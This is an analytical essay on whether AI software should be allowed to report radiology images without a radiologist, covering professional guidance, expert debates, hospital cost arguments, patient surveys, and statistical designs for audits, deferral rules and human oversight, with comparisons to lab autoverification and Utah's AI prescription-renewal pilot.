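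In 2026 the ACR's council approved guidance on imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The ACR says the guidance covers testing software locally, watching for performance drift and deciding in advance when to stop using it. The text put to the council also recommends that only physicians who could read the images unaided use AI. However, the college describes such documents as educational, not a legal standard.

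On 1 December 2026 the ACR launched an accreditation programme for radiology departments that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). It will assess how departments govern, deploy and monitor their software, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026). The college is building much of the supervision that autonomous reporting would need, while still asking for a physician on each case.

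The Ghana Association of Radiologists has taken one of the firmest positions in favour of human sign-off. In 2026 it told diagnostic centres to stop issuing AI reports without a licensed doctor's authorisation or face legal consequences, according to NewsGhana's *Ghana Radiologists Reject Unsupervised AI Imaging Reports*. The rule could protect patients from poor software, but it could also leave some patients with no report, because Ghana has far fewer radiologists per person than Europe or the United States.

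### Would software miss what a radiologist notices?

In Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford argues for keeping a person in the loop. Suppose software finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists find 90%. A radiologist could still recognise some of the 5% the software missed, because she uses the patient's history and her knowledge of disease. The gain depends on her not dismissing too many of the nodules the software found.

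Incidental findings are a stronger reason to keep a radiologist for ordinary hospital scans than for screening. A patient who has a CT scan after a car accident may also have a kidney tumour, and a program that looks only for fractures will miss it. Software makers can add more diseases to those a program looks for, but a radiologist can notice an abnormality that nobody thought to include.

Fleishon and Haffty conceded in their letter, however, that radiologists often see emphysema, fatty liver or weak bones on scans done for other reasons, and that these findings end up buried in reports and never reach the patient's list of medical problems. They proposed autonomous software that would detect such diseases and send the results directly to the patient's care team. They were willing to let AI act alone when it added a finding, but not when it closed an examination. The distinction is sensible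 because a false finding usually leads to another test, while a false all-clear may lead to no follow-up.

### Who will train the next radiologists?

Radiologists learn what disease looks like partly by reading thousands of normal images. If software handles most of the normal ones, trainees will see far fewer. Annemiek Snoeckx, who chairs radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, asked a European congress in 2026 who would teach when radiologists were no longer the experts. AuntMinnieEurope reports that she called chest X-rays "one of the hardest exams to interpret well", although many people consider them basic. She described the fear that trainees will never develop deep pattern recognition if the system flags everything, and a more hopeful possibility, that AI will catch subtle disease and leave radiologists more time for abnormal scans.

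The concern is serious, but a legal duty to read every image is an inefficient way to address it. A hospital could release the software's normal result at once and have trainees read the same image later, without seeing the answer. The trainees would get practice without making the patient wait, and their disagreements with the software might reveal some of its mistakes. The hospital would have to pay for their time, and might be reluctant to if it adopted AI to save money. Legislators could require this training without requiring a radiologist's signature on each report.

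### Is a chest X-ray like a blood count?

At RSNA's meeting in December 2025, Saurabh Jha and Warren Gefter, chest radiologists at the University of Pennsylvania, debated autonomous reading of chest X-rays by AI. Jha argued that a chest X-ray is no longer a diagnosis but a data point. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* quotes him as saying "It's like a white blood cell count," a test that a machine does without a pathologist recounting the cells.

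Jha's example was the portable X-ray, which staff take at the bedside, often in intensive care. He said the report only needs to state where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a collapsed lung. He still wanted a human on the loop, with radiologists involved but not for every X-ray, and said their role would become quality control.

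The comparison with a blood count is better than it may first seem, because laboratories regularly test their machines with samples of known content, and the machines flag unusual blood for a person to examine under a microscope. A hospital could supervise X-ray software in much the same way.

But an X-ray, unlike a blood count, also shows things that nobody asked about. If an intensive-care patient's X-ray shows a well-placed feeding tube and a small lung tumour, Jha's short report would cover the tube and leave out the tumour. Checking the tubes is also difficult. Members of the audience pointed out that patients now have an enormous variety of devices, each with its own correct position and ways of failing, and that developers would have to train the software on all of them.

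According to Klenske, Gefter replied that current AI is not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough for total autonomy, which he called "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". He cited bizarre errors in AI-written reports, including a left hip replacement on a chest X-ray and comparisons with earlier scans that did not exist. He also said that autonomous AI would need continuous, real-time alerts for performance drift, and that no such alerts existed. Vara's monitoring system, announced nine months later, may partly meet that need, but only for breast screening.

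The two men disagreed less than the debate format suggested. Gefter argued against autonomy, but he was objecting to software that reads *all* chest X-rays. He said AI performs well at identifying chest X-rays that are normal or show nothing needing action, and at tuberculosis screening where radiologists are scarce. He wanted software to read the cases it could classify with certainty and pass the rest to a radiologist. A law requiring a radiologist on every report would prohibit that arrangement.

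Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford who judged the debate, sided with neither man. She compared four AI models that write reports. Radiologists accepted 28% to 67% of the reports, depending on the model, and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations, by which she means statements with no basis in the model's input. Hong concluded that AI can help write reports but is "just not ready to sign them", according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*.

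Her figures are a strong argument against letting a hospital choose any report-writing model and send out its text unread. They have little bearing on ChestLink or Vara's software, which sort examinations and don't compose a description from scratch. Hong also said that autonomy requires "zero hallucination", a standard no human reader would meet if it covered every kind of error. In the large comparison described earlier, radiologists' reports omitted findings at almost the same rate as AI reports. A fairer requirement would be that the software causes no more serious harm than the radiologists it replaces.

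In a poll by RSNA's conference newspaper, 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The poll was informal, RSNA does not say how many people answered, and those who did were probably mostly radiologists with strong views. The question was also about *totally* autonomous interpretation, so a respondent could side with Gefter and still accept software that reports clearly normal X-rays on its own. The poll therefore shows that Jha has some support within the profession, but not how much. When a speaker at the session asked the audience about wide-ranging autonomous reading, their answers suggested it might be 20 years away.

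### Katz's plan to let AI read first

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At the Crain's panel in March 2026 where David Lubarsky made his "3 times out of 10,000" claim, Katz said that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it. Software would read mammograms and X-rays first, and radiologists would check only the abnormal ones. According to Radiology Business, he expected major savings and better access to breast screening. He asked the other chief executives why they shouldn't press New York to change its rules.

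Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a hospital system with tight margins, said the change would be "a game-changer" for a safety-net institution, one that treats many poor or uninsured patients. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) credits Katz with saying that AI is better than people at finding breast cancer, but Radiology Business credits Lubarsky.

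Katz's strongest argument is about how a public hospital should spend a limited budget. A radiologist can't work on difficult scans or biopsies while she is confirming normal mammograms. In the Spanish trial, such readings rarely found a cancer. If a hospital can't hire enough radiologists, requiring them to read everything may delay care for patients who are more likely to be ill.

Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately cause "patient harm and death". Some women would be harmed, because the software would miss cancers that a radiologist would have found. But that doesn't settle whether to allow AI-only reading, because radiologists also miss cancers and recall healthy women. Suhail has a better argument if he means that Katz was ready to proceed without first testing his own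 proposal in a trial.

The Doctors Council (2026), a union that represents physicians in Katz's hospitals, also objected, and called on management to "value healers over algorithms". Its president, Frances Quee, wrote that the union welcomed technology that strengthens physicians' judgment without replacing it. In the statement, the union appealed to clinical expertise and the needs of under-resourced communities, but did not discuss whether AI would find more or fewer cancers.

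Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned how much replacing radiologists would save. In an April 2026 talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he said that radiology labour accounts for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion annual budget. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, before paying for the software. That is less than 8% of the $1.2 billion deficit the system expects within four years.

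Brunner went too far in suggesting that this would make no difference to the bottom line, since $92 million could pay for many other services. But his figures suggest that AI can't fix a public hospital system's finances. The savings might be larger or smaller in New York, for which Katz gave no figures. They would also depend on insurers, because a hospital that saved a physician's salary could lose Medicare's interpretation fee. For mammograms, changing New York's rules would not be enough, because federal rules would still require a physician.

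### How long do patients wait, and does the delay harm them?

The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for radiologists, estimated in its 2024 workforce census that the country had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed, and expected the gap to reach 39% by 2029. NHS England wants hospitals to report scans within four weeks, but hundreds of thousands of results a year take longer, according to the college's analysis. The college has used these figures to ask for more training places, but supporters of autonomous reporting can use them to argue that patients can't wait for new radiologists to train.

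The number of radiologists in the United States will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades, according to a projection cited by Assodigitale. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which the ACR founded, projected in 2025 that imaging use would grow by 17% to 27% by 2055, depending on the type of scan. If both projections are right, supply will roughly keep pace with demand, but the present shortage will persist. Forecasts that far ahead are very uncertain, especially since AI could change how many scans one radiologist can read.

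American evidence on delays is patchier because the United States has no single national health service to count late reports. In *How California should watch medical AI*, Golshani says he sometimes opens a scan that has been waiting in the queue and finds appendicitis, a broken hip or bleeding in the brain in an outpatient whose symptoms nobody had marked as urgent. He says such cases are uncommon but gives no rate. He also builds clinical software, so he has a stake in the problem.

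The clearest British example of harm comes from Portsmouth, where the Care Quality Commission found in 2017 that more than 20,000 chest X-rays at Queen Alexandra Hospital had not been read by a radiologist or another suitably trained clinician. The hospital had left them to other doctors, some of whom were junior and had not been trained to read them. Three patients with lung cancer suffered serious harm.

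Both sides can use this case. It shows the danger of leaving X-rays without an expert reader, which is the main fear about autonomous software. But the UK already required hospitals to record a clinical evaluation of every X-ray, and Portsmouth still lacked the staff to do it well. If the realistic alternative to software is an untrained doctor or a month's delay, comparing it with a prompt reading by a radiologist makes the software look worse than it is.

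Faster reading also helps patients only if slow reading is what delays their care, and in the LungIMPACT trial it wasn't. Katz hopes for wider access to breast screening, but removing the radiologist won't let a clinic screen more women if it has too few mammography machines or technologists to operate them.

### What do patients want?

For *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2021), Ongena, Yakar and colleagues surveyed 922 Dutch women aged 16 to 75 from a panel designed to represent the Dutch population. Most (77.8%) agreed that a human check was necessary when AI read screening mammograms. They were more divided over letting AI select which mammograms a second person should read, with 41.7% against and 31.5% in favour.

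In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults how they would feel if their own healthcare provider relied on AI for things like diagnosing disease and recommending treatments. Sixty per cent said they would be uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. Yet 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. The wording may explain much of the difference, because the first question was about a provider who relies on AI and the second was about a particular test that uses it.

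These surveys support the claim that many people want a human involved, but they are much weaker evidence that people would insist on one whatever the drawbacks. Respondents to neither survey had to choose between a normal result from software today and a radiologist's report in four weeks. Both surveys also came before the main results of the large breast-screening trials, which might have changed some minds.

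Patients' trust matters to public health. If women stopped attending breast screening because they distrusted results from software, more cancers could go undetected than the software would have missed. A programme could tell women when no radiologist has read their mammogram and let them ask for one. That would respect the wishes of those who want a human reader without requiring one for everyone, though women who read the invitation carefully would be more likely to use the option.

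### Who would gain or lose money?

| Party | Financial interest |
|---|---|
| Radiologists and the ACR | Salaries and reading fees depend on work that only physicians may do, and the ACR runs programmes that assess how hospitals use AI |
| The Doctors Council | Represents physicians whose jobs Katz's plan could remove |
| Katz, Lubarsky and Scott | Run hospitals that could spend less on radiologists |
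| AI companies | Could charge more for software that replaces a reading than for software that assists with one |

American radiologists earn roughly $500,000 a year, according to recent pay surveys, so they have a lot of money at stake. The ACR's position on other staff also fits its members' interests. According to Imaging Technology News (2026), the ACR supports a bill that would let Medicare pay for work by radiologist assistants, who are technologists with advanced training, but only when they work in a team led by a radiologist. There are safety reasons for such a rule, but it also keeps radiologists in control of the work and the payments.

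AI companies have a lot of money at stake in whether the law requires a radiologist. Aidoc, which sells radiology software, raised $150 million from Goldman Sachs and other investors in April 2026, according to Radiology Business (2026). Many others are small. *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (GigHz, 2026) reports that 502 of the 740 companies with an AI device on the FDA's list have only one. But not every company would benefit from abolishing the requirement. One that sells an aid for radiologists may prefer that a physician keep signing the reports, because the physician then bears much of the legal risk.

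Jha and Gefter are harder to dismiss as self-interested. Jha is a radiologist arguing that his profession should give up some of its work, although he expects it to get different work in return. Gefter has retired as head of chest radiology, so he has less to lose than most people who agree with him.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, proposes a model bill for American states that would create a legal route for AI to provide clinical services. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would also have legislators formally find that regulation must not protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". The institute compares AI to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also took on tasks once reserved for doctors. Lonsdale has interests of his own, because his firm invests in technology companies.

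A rule that protects radiologists' incomes can also protect patients' lives, so it isn't wrong just because its supporters profit from it. Their influence is still a reason for legislators to look for independent evidence. At the RSNA debate, Elizabeth O'Hare, the society's director of government relations, said that policymakers are waiting for the radiology community to signal that particular problems with AI have been resolved. If so, radiologists would help decide when software that might replace their work is ready.

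## What must a requirement say to make human review effective?

If a rule requires only that a human review each case, a hospital can comply even when the reviewer catches no errors. To be effective, the rule must define the reviewer's task, give her the time and authority to do it, and require the hospital to measure whether she catches errors. Where having a human read every case adds little, the rule can require audits instead.

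### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, many about courts, policing and welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

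Green found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. American judges, for example, have often overridden algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which pushed up detention rates. Second, the promise of a human check makes officials more willing to adopt a faulty system and lets them blame the checker when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

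Green wants the scrutiny to come before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan.

His criteria would not always leave a person in charge. He would rely mainly on the algorithm if it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little individual discretion, because too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Judging whether a mammogram is normal arguably needs less discretion than sentencing a defendant, so his argument could support autonomous reporting if the evidence were good enough. Deciding whether a frail 90-year-old should have a biopsy needs far more discretion than judging the mammogram.

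The first flaw is less clear-cut than Green suggests. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes software that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Its accusations were wrong 93% of the time when no person was involved, and 44% when a person reviewed them. The two sets of cases may have differed, but the reviewers probably prevented many false accusations. They also let many through, which supports Green's main point that human review is no substitute for fixing or withdrawing faulty software.

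*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on oversight also uses artificial tasks. That weakens the case for Green's pessimism, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the oversight, which seems right for a safeguard that patients depend on. The American rule that makers of cancer-scoring software must test it with readers partly meets that burden, but such a test doesn't show how many of the software's errors a radiologist catches at the end of a long shift.

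Public approval is harder to apply to hospitals. A city council can debate whether the police should use facial recognition, but it couldn't usefully vote on every update to a mammography program.

### What is the reviewer for?

Crootof and colleagues object that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what the person should do. They list nine possible roles, some of which have nothing to do with accuracy. The table applies the most relevant roles to radiology.

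| Role | What a radiologist would need |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Time to read the image, and the power to change the result |
| Adjusting for the patient's situation | The patient's history and earlier images |
| Correcting bias | Results for whole groups of patients, because one X-ray can't reveal a pattern |
| Taking over when the software fails | Enough colleagues, and enough practice at reading unaided |
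| Giving the patient reasons | Information about how the software reached its result |
| Being accountable | Power, information, judgment and time |
| Protecting radiologists' jobs | Only to be present |

If a requirement names the reviewer's role, people can test whether the reviewer fulfils it. Naming the role also exposes the motives for requiring review. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals who want to protect their jobs tend to argue that they are needed to correct errors. If correcting errors is really the aim, a legislator should also ask whether better software would do it more effectively than a radiologist.

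Once the role is clear, they would regulate the person, the software and the organisation together, as American regulators do for trains and nuclear plants. Designers of automatic train-stopping systems must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time and tell her promptly what the system has done and why. The screen may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so the assumptions can later be checked against experience. A hospital under a similar rule might have to write down that it expects its radiologists to catch half of what the software misses, and then check whether they do.

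Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the combined system of software and human overseer. Manufacturers had to build software that people could oversee, and users only had to follow the instructions. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by giving hospitals duties, but it sets no limit on reviewers' workload.

Rules as detailed as those for trains are expensive and would be hard to write for reading rooms that use dozens of different programs. Crootof and colleagues accept that making a human reviewer effective may take more regulation than it is worth, and that performance standards and audits will sometimes work better.

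*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a simpler test. An overseer is effective if she can change the outcome, knows enough to see when she should, is in a fit state to act, and wants to do the job properly. The consultant who releases forty reports with one click fails the first two conditions if she can't edit the reports and hasn't seen the images, even if she is conscientious and well rested. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the error itself must be detectable. No rule about reviewers will help them find a tumour that dense tissue completely hides.

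### Should the radiologist see the AI's answer first?

Anchoring and automation bias are reasons to have the radiologist read the image before seeing the AI's output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. Green sees promise in making people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. The jury experiment suggests that this could also reduce a radiologist's liability.

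The UK's Royal College of Radiologists seems to favour the opposite order in its draft guidance, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*. (RIS and PACS are the systems that manage a department's work and store its images.) One of its standards requires the AI's analysis to be complete and available before a person starts to interpret the images. Otherwise a radiologist might finish a report, receive an alert about a brain bleed she had missed, and have to reopen the case. The draft warns that she could then be anchored to her first reading.

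The same draft recommends hiding the AI's marks from trainees until they have interpreted the image themselves. It therefore says that marks a reader can switch on and off are preferable. Some products save the marks permanently on a copy of the image, and a trainee who has seen them can't "unsee" them.

These recommendations are compatible, because a result can be available without being displayed. The software could finish its analysis and reorder the queue first, and the system could hide the software's marks until the radiologist has recorded a provisional opinion. The draft does not recommend this for qualified radiologists, although the Dratsch experiment suggests that they need it too.

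The main objection is the extra time. The draft's first standard is that AI must not add to radiologists' burden, and a hurried radiologist could enter "normal" each time to reveal the AI's result. A hospital could instead hide the result at first in a random tenth of cases. This would take less time, keep radiologists in practice and show whether their unaided reading was getting worse.

The Royal College of Radiologists also wants every AI result to come with a list of the abnormalities the software looked for, and its sensitivity and specificity for each. The radiologist can then see where she can expect no help, such as with a tumour on a head scan that the software checked only for bleeding and fractures. The college's *draft reporting standards* also call for reports to show which content came from AI.

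### Time to read and freedom to disagree

A minimum reading time is simple to log, but a radiologist can easily evade it by leaving an image open without looking at it. It would also suit some cases badly, since checking the position of a feeding tube takes less time than searching a smoker's X-ray for cancer.

A limit on caseload is harder to evade and reduces fatigue, but the right number is difficult to choose. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds for an examination tagged as normal, a radiologist could read about 740 in eight hours without a break, so even a limit of 500 a day would allow very fast reading. It would be better to require each hospital to test how many errors its radiologists catch at the pace it expects, and to set the limit accordingly.

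Authority to overrule the software means little if overruling it is risky. Crootof and colleagues describe American doctors who must consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids. The company that makes it insists that its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution.

Disagreeing with the software takes longer than accepting its result, so a radiologist who disagrees is more likely to miss a productivity target. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, where an employer measures throughput, overriding the software should not harm a reviewer's career. A hospital could, for instance, leave disputed cases out of its speed targets.

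Some American agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval when staff override a risk score. That may prevent careless overrides, but it makes agreement the easier choice. A more balanced rule would ask the radiologist for a short reason whether she accepts or dismisses an alert. The hospital should still be able to act if her overrides are repeatedly wrong, which was the California hospitals' concern about AB 2575.

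### How can a hospital tell whether reviewers catch errors?

The rate at which reviewers overrule the software does not by itself show whether their review is effective. Green cites official guidance that a decision should count as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A hospital that responded by setting a target for overruling the software could harm patients. If the software is wrong in one of 100 cases, a radiologist who overrules it in five of those 100 must be wrong in at least four.

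*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight. It recommends recording the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, and examining individual cases. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for employers who must comply with the AI Act, asks how they log overrides and whether the overrides lead to improvements in the system.

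For radiology, the log needs to include what happened to the patient. When a radiologist dismisses an alert, the hospital should check whether a later scan or biopsy found the disease. When she adds a finding, it should check whether further tests confirmed it. Over time, this shows how many of her overrides were right.

Measuring how many of the software's misses a radiologist catches takes far too long this way. At PRAIM's rate of one cancer per 5,800 examinations labelled normal, she would have to read about 290,000 such examinations to see 50 of these cancers.

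*Seeded test cases* are much faster. The hospital mixes old images of confirmed tumours that the software missed into the radiologist's worklist, without telling her which they are. If she catches 20 out of 50, her catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. That estimate is imprecise, but good enough to distinguish a useful check from a nearly useless one.

Seeding has drawbacks. Radiologists may recognise the old images, or read more carefully because they know there are tests. Each test takes time that could go to real patients, and the hospital must keep test reports out of patients' medical records. But finding a tumour now and then may help a radiologist stay alert. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that overseers need sustained motivation and engagement as well as knowledge and control.

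*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests using cases known to be wrong in training, which avoids the risk to medical records. But training alone isn't enough, because Green cites research that found it doesn't eliminate automation bias.

### When one click approves forty reports

Batch approval is the hardest case because it can look like a review of every patient. Suppose the consultant can now open and edit all forty reports, but opens only four at random before releasing them all. If one of the forty patients has a tumour that the software missed, the chance that she looked at that patient's X-ray is one in ten. The other 36 reports carry her name although she has not seen the images. California's AB 1979 may allow this.

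Reading all forty examinations at PRAIM's 39 seconds each would take 26 minutes. If legislators think every patient should have this check, they should require the system to release a report only after the radiologist has opened the image and made a separate decision on it. Radiologists could still read many examinations in one session, as they often do in screening.

If legislators think those 26 minutes are better spent elsewhere, they can allow the arrangement but should classify it as human-on-the-loop. The report should state that no clinician has read the image, and the consultant should be responsible for supervising the software, not for forty readings she didn't do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that the law should recognise how effective different arrangements are and assign responsibility accordingly, because otherwise the human becomes a scapegoat for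 failures she often couldn't control.

### Sending only some cases to a person

A *deferral rule* sends an examination to a radiologist only if her reading is likely to be worth the time. The choice of rule matters because, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and not only on how competent they are. One possible rule is to send the examination to a radiologist if:

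*q* × *v* > 1

Here *q* is the chance that she would find disease the software missed, and *v* is the most examinations the programme is willing to read to find one more case.

Suppose a breast-screening programme sets *v* at 5,000. It should then send a mammogram to a radiologist if the chance of finding a missed cancer is above one in 5,000, and let the software close the rest. The examinations that PRAIM's software labelled normal would on average fall just below this cut-off, at one in 5,800. Those that AITIC's software closed would on average be well above it, at one in 1,800.

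However, the most suspicious examinations that the software closes are more likely to show cancer than the average one, so the programme should apply the rule to those rather than to the average. The rule also leaves out the false alarms that human reading causes, and counting them would be a reason to close more examinations. *v* is a value judgment about how much reading time a cancer diagnosis is worth, so the public should know who chose it.

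The rule works only if the software estimates risk well. The programme should therefore also send some examinations to a radiologist whatever their score, such as those of women with symptoms or those from a type of scanner on which the software has not been tested.

### How many audits does it take to show that software is safe?

To find out how much disease the software misses in the examinations it closes, a hospital can have radiologists read a random sample. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* audited examinations contain no miss is:

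(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small miss rates, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Audited examinations, with no miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 300 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

It therefore takes about 10,000 audits without a miss to show that software misses fewer than 3 in 10,000, the rate Lubarsky claimed. One radiologist, spending 39 seconds on each, could do the reading in about 108 hours, which is manageable for a national programme. But a site that screens 2,000 women a month, closes 57% of the examinations and audits a tenth of those would need more than seven years. Sites could pool their results, although a good average might hide one bad site. A major software update could also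 make the earlier audits irrelevant.

Good software could easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is one in 10,000, an audit of 10,000 cases has only a 37% chance of finding no misses. A single miss raises the upper bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. A larger audit can allow for a few misses, since three in 30,000 would give an upper bound of 2.6 in 10,000. Regulators should set the sample size and the permitted number of misses in advance, so that a hospital can't keep sampling until the result looks good.

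### Why a clean audit may still overlook cancers

A clean audit shows only that the auditor found no cancer. Suppose auditors detect 60% of the cancers that the software missed. After 10,000 clean audits, the upper bound on the rate of missed cancers would be 5 in 10,000 instead of 3, and the hospital would need almost 17,000 clean audits to lower it to 3. Auditors who know that the software called every image normal may detect even fewer cancers. The hospital should therefore mix these images into the ordinary worklist and hide the software's result.

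Any auditor will miss some cancers, so the hospital also needs follow-up data from later scans and cancer registries. These data overcount misses, because they include cancers that were not yet visible, or did not yet exist, at the time of the examination. Some interval cancers also appear when two radiologists read every mammogram, as in MASAI's control group, so a programme should compare its follow-up results with those of human readers.

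A programme needs both follow-up and audits, because follow-up takes years and an audit can reveal a serious problem within weeks. Follow-up is harder for chest X-rays because many patients have no further scan.

### When should all cases go back to radiologists?

A programme that closes examinations without a radiologist also needs a rule for when to stop. The Royal College of Radiologists warns in its draft that a software failure, drift or a new version can change how well AI performs. The UK's national commission on AI in healthcare has recommended continuous monitoring in real-world use, according to the College's *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). Vara's automatic return to full reading follows an engineering principle, described by Crootof and colleagues, that a machine with a problem should switch to something safe, such as stopping.

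The difficulty is choosing the trigger. Suppose a programme audits 1,000 closed examinations a month and accepts a miss rate of 3 in 10,000.

| Trigger for full reading | False alarms if the miss rate is acceptable | Average time to react if the miss rate triples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two misses in a month | One every 27 months | 4 months |
| Three misses in a month | One every 23 years | 16 months |

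The stricter trigger would sometimes return thousands of examinations to radiologists unnecessarily, while the looser one could leave a dangerous fault in place for more than a year. More audits would reduce both risks, and faster signals, such as a sudden jump in the share of examinations labelled normal, could prompt an extra audit. The rule should also require radiologists to re-read the examinations the software has closed since the last satisfactory audit, because the fault may have begun long before the trigger was met.

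## How do other occupations handle the same question?

Some occupations require two people at the controls, while others let a machine send out results that nobody has checked. Most of these rules exist to prevent errors. A few also protect a person's right to make her case to a human before she loses a job or is refused treatment, and that right matters even if the software is accurate.

| Field | What a person must do | Harm the rule addresses | What is known of its effect |
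|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blood tests | Supervise the software and examine results it holds back | A wrong result | Laboratories have worked this way for decades |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Authorise every renewal, for now | An unsafe or outdated prescription | Doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals |
| Psychotherapy in Illinois | Conduct the therapy | Harmful advice to vulnerable people | No good evidence yet |
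| Health insurance in California | Make every refusal on medical grounds | Wrongly refused care | Hard to judge, because insurers need not publish review times |
| Employment in California | Find other evidence before disciplining or dismissing someone | Unfair punishment | The rule starts in July 2027 |
| Court filings | Check the filing and sign it | Invented cases that mislead a court | Invented cases still reach the courts |
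| Airliners | Fly with two pilots | A crash after one pilot's error or illness | Nobody has shown that one pilot is as safe |

### Blood tests that nobody checks before release

Many hospital laboratories release routine blood results automatically, a practice called *autoverification*. For example, after an analyser measures the potassium in a patient's blood, software applies fixed rules before sending the result to the doctor. The software holds the result for a laboratory worker to investigate if the analyser reported a fault, the sample looks damaged, or the value is very different from the patient's previous one.

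*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes 13 years of this practice at one American hospital. The share of results released automatically rose from 40% to 99.5%, though this doesn't measure how often those results were correct. The software's rules also caught rare errors, such as a result showing more albumin than total protein, which is impossible because the total includes albumin.

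Laboratories check accuracy with samples of known content, and they stop releasing results if the analyser gets one wrong. Such a sample goes through the same chemical measurement as a patient's blood, so a correct reading is good evidence that the next patient's result will be correct too. An old X-ray with a known tumour is a weaker test, because software that recognises that tumour may still miss one with a different shape.

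A blood result also leaves more for the doctor to do than a radiology report does. She receives a number and decides what it means for her patient, whereas a report that a chest X-ray is normal already includes an interpretation of the image.

### Utah's plan to reduce the checks on prescription renewals

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A 2024 state law lets Utah suspend rules temporarily to test AI.

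A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software compares the prescription with pharmacy records from Surescripts, a national network, and asks her about side effects, allergies, symptoms and other medicines. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change a dose. If the case is complicated or the records conflict, it must pass the request to a doctor. The software can renew about 190 drugs, but not controlled substances or injections.

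The signed text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out a gradual reduction in human review:

| Stage | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

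The first stage has a human in the loop and the last has a human on the loop. In the middle stage, a doctor reviews every case, but only after the pharmacy has received the prescription. This review could still prevent much of the harm from a drug that causes trouble over several weeks, but not from one that causes a dangerous reaction on the first day.

The state also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI issued, so the prescription would name someone who isn't answerable to the regulator for that decision. Patients keep their right to sue.

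### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, having learned about it only after the launch. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That answered the board's concern about the first stage, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later stages, when most renewals would go out without review.

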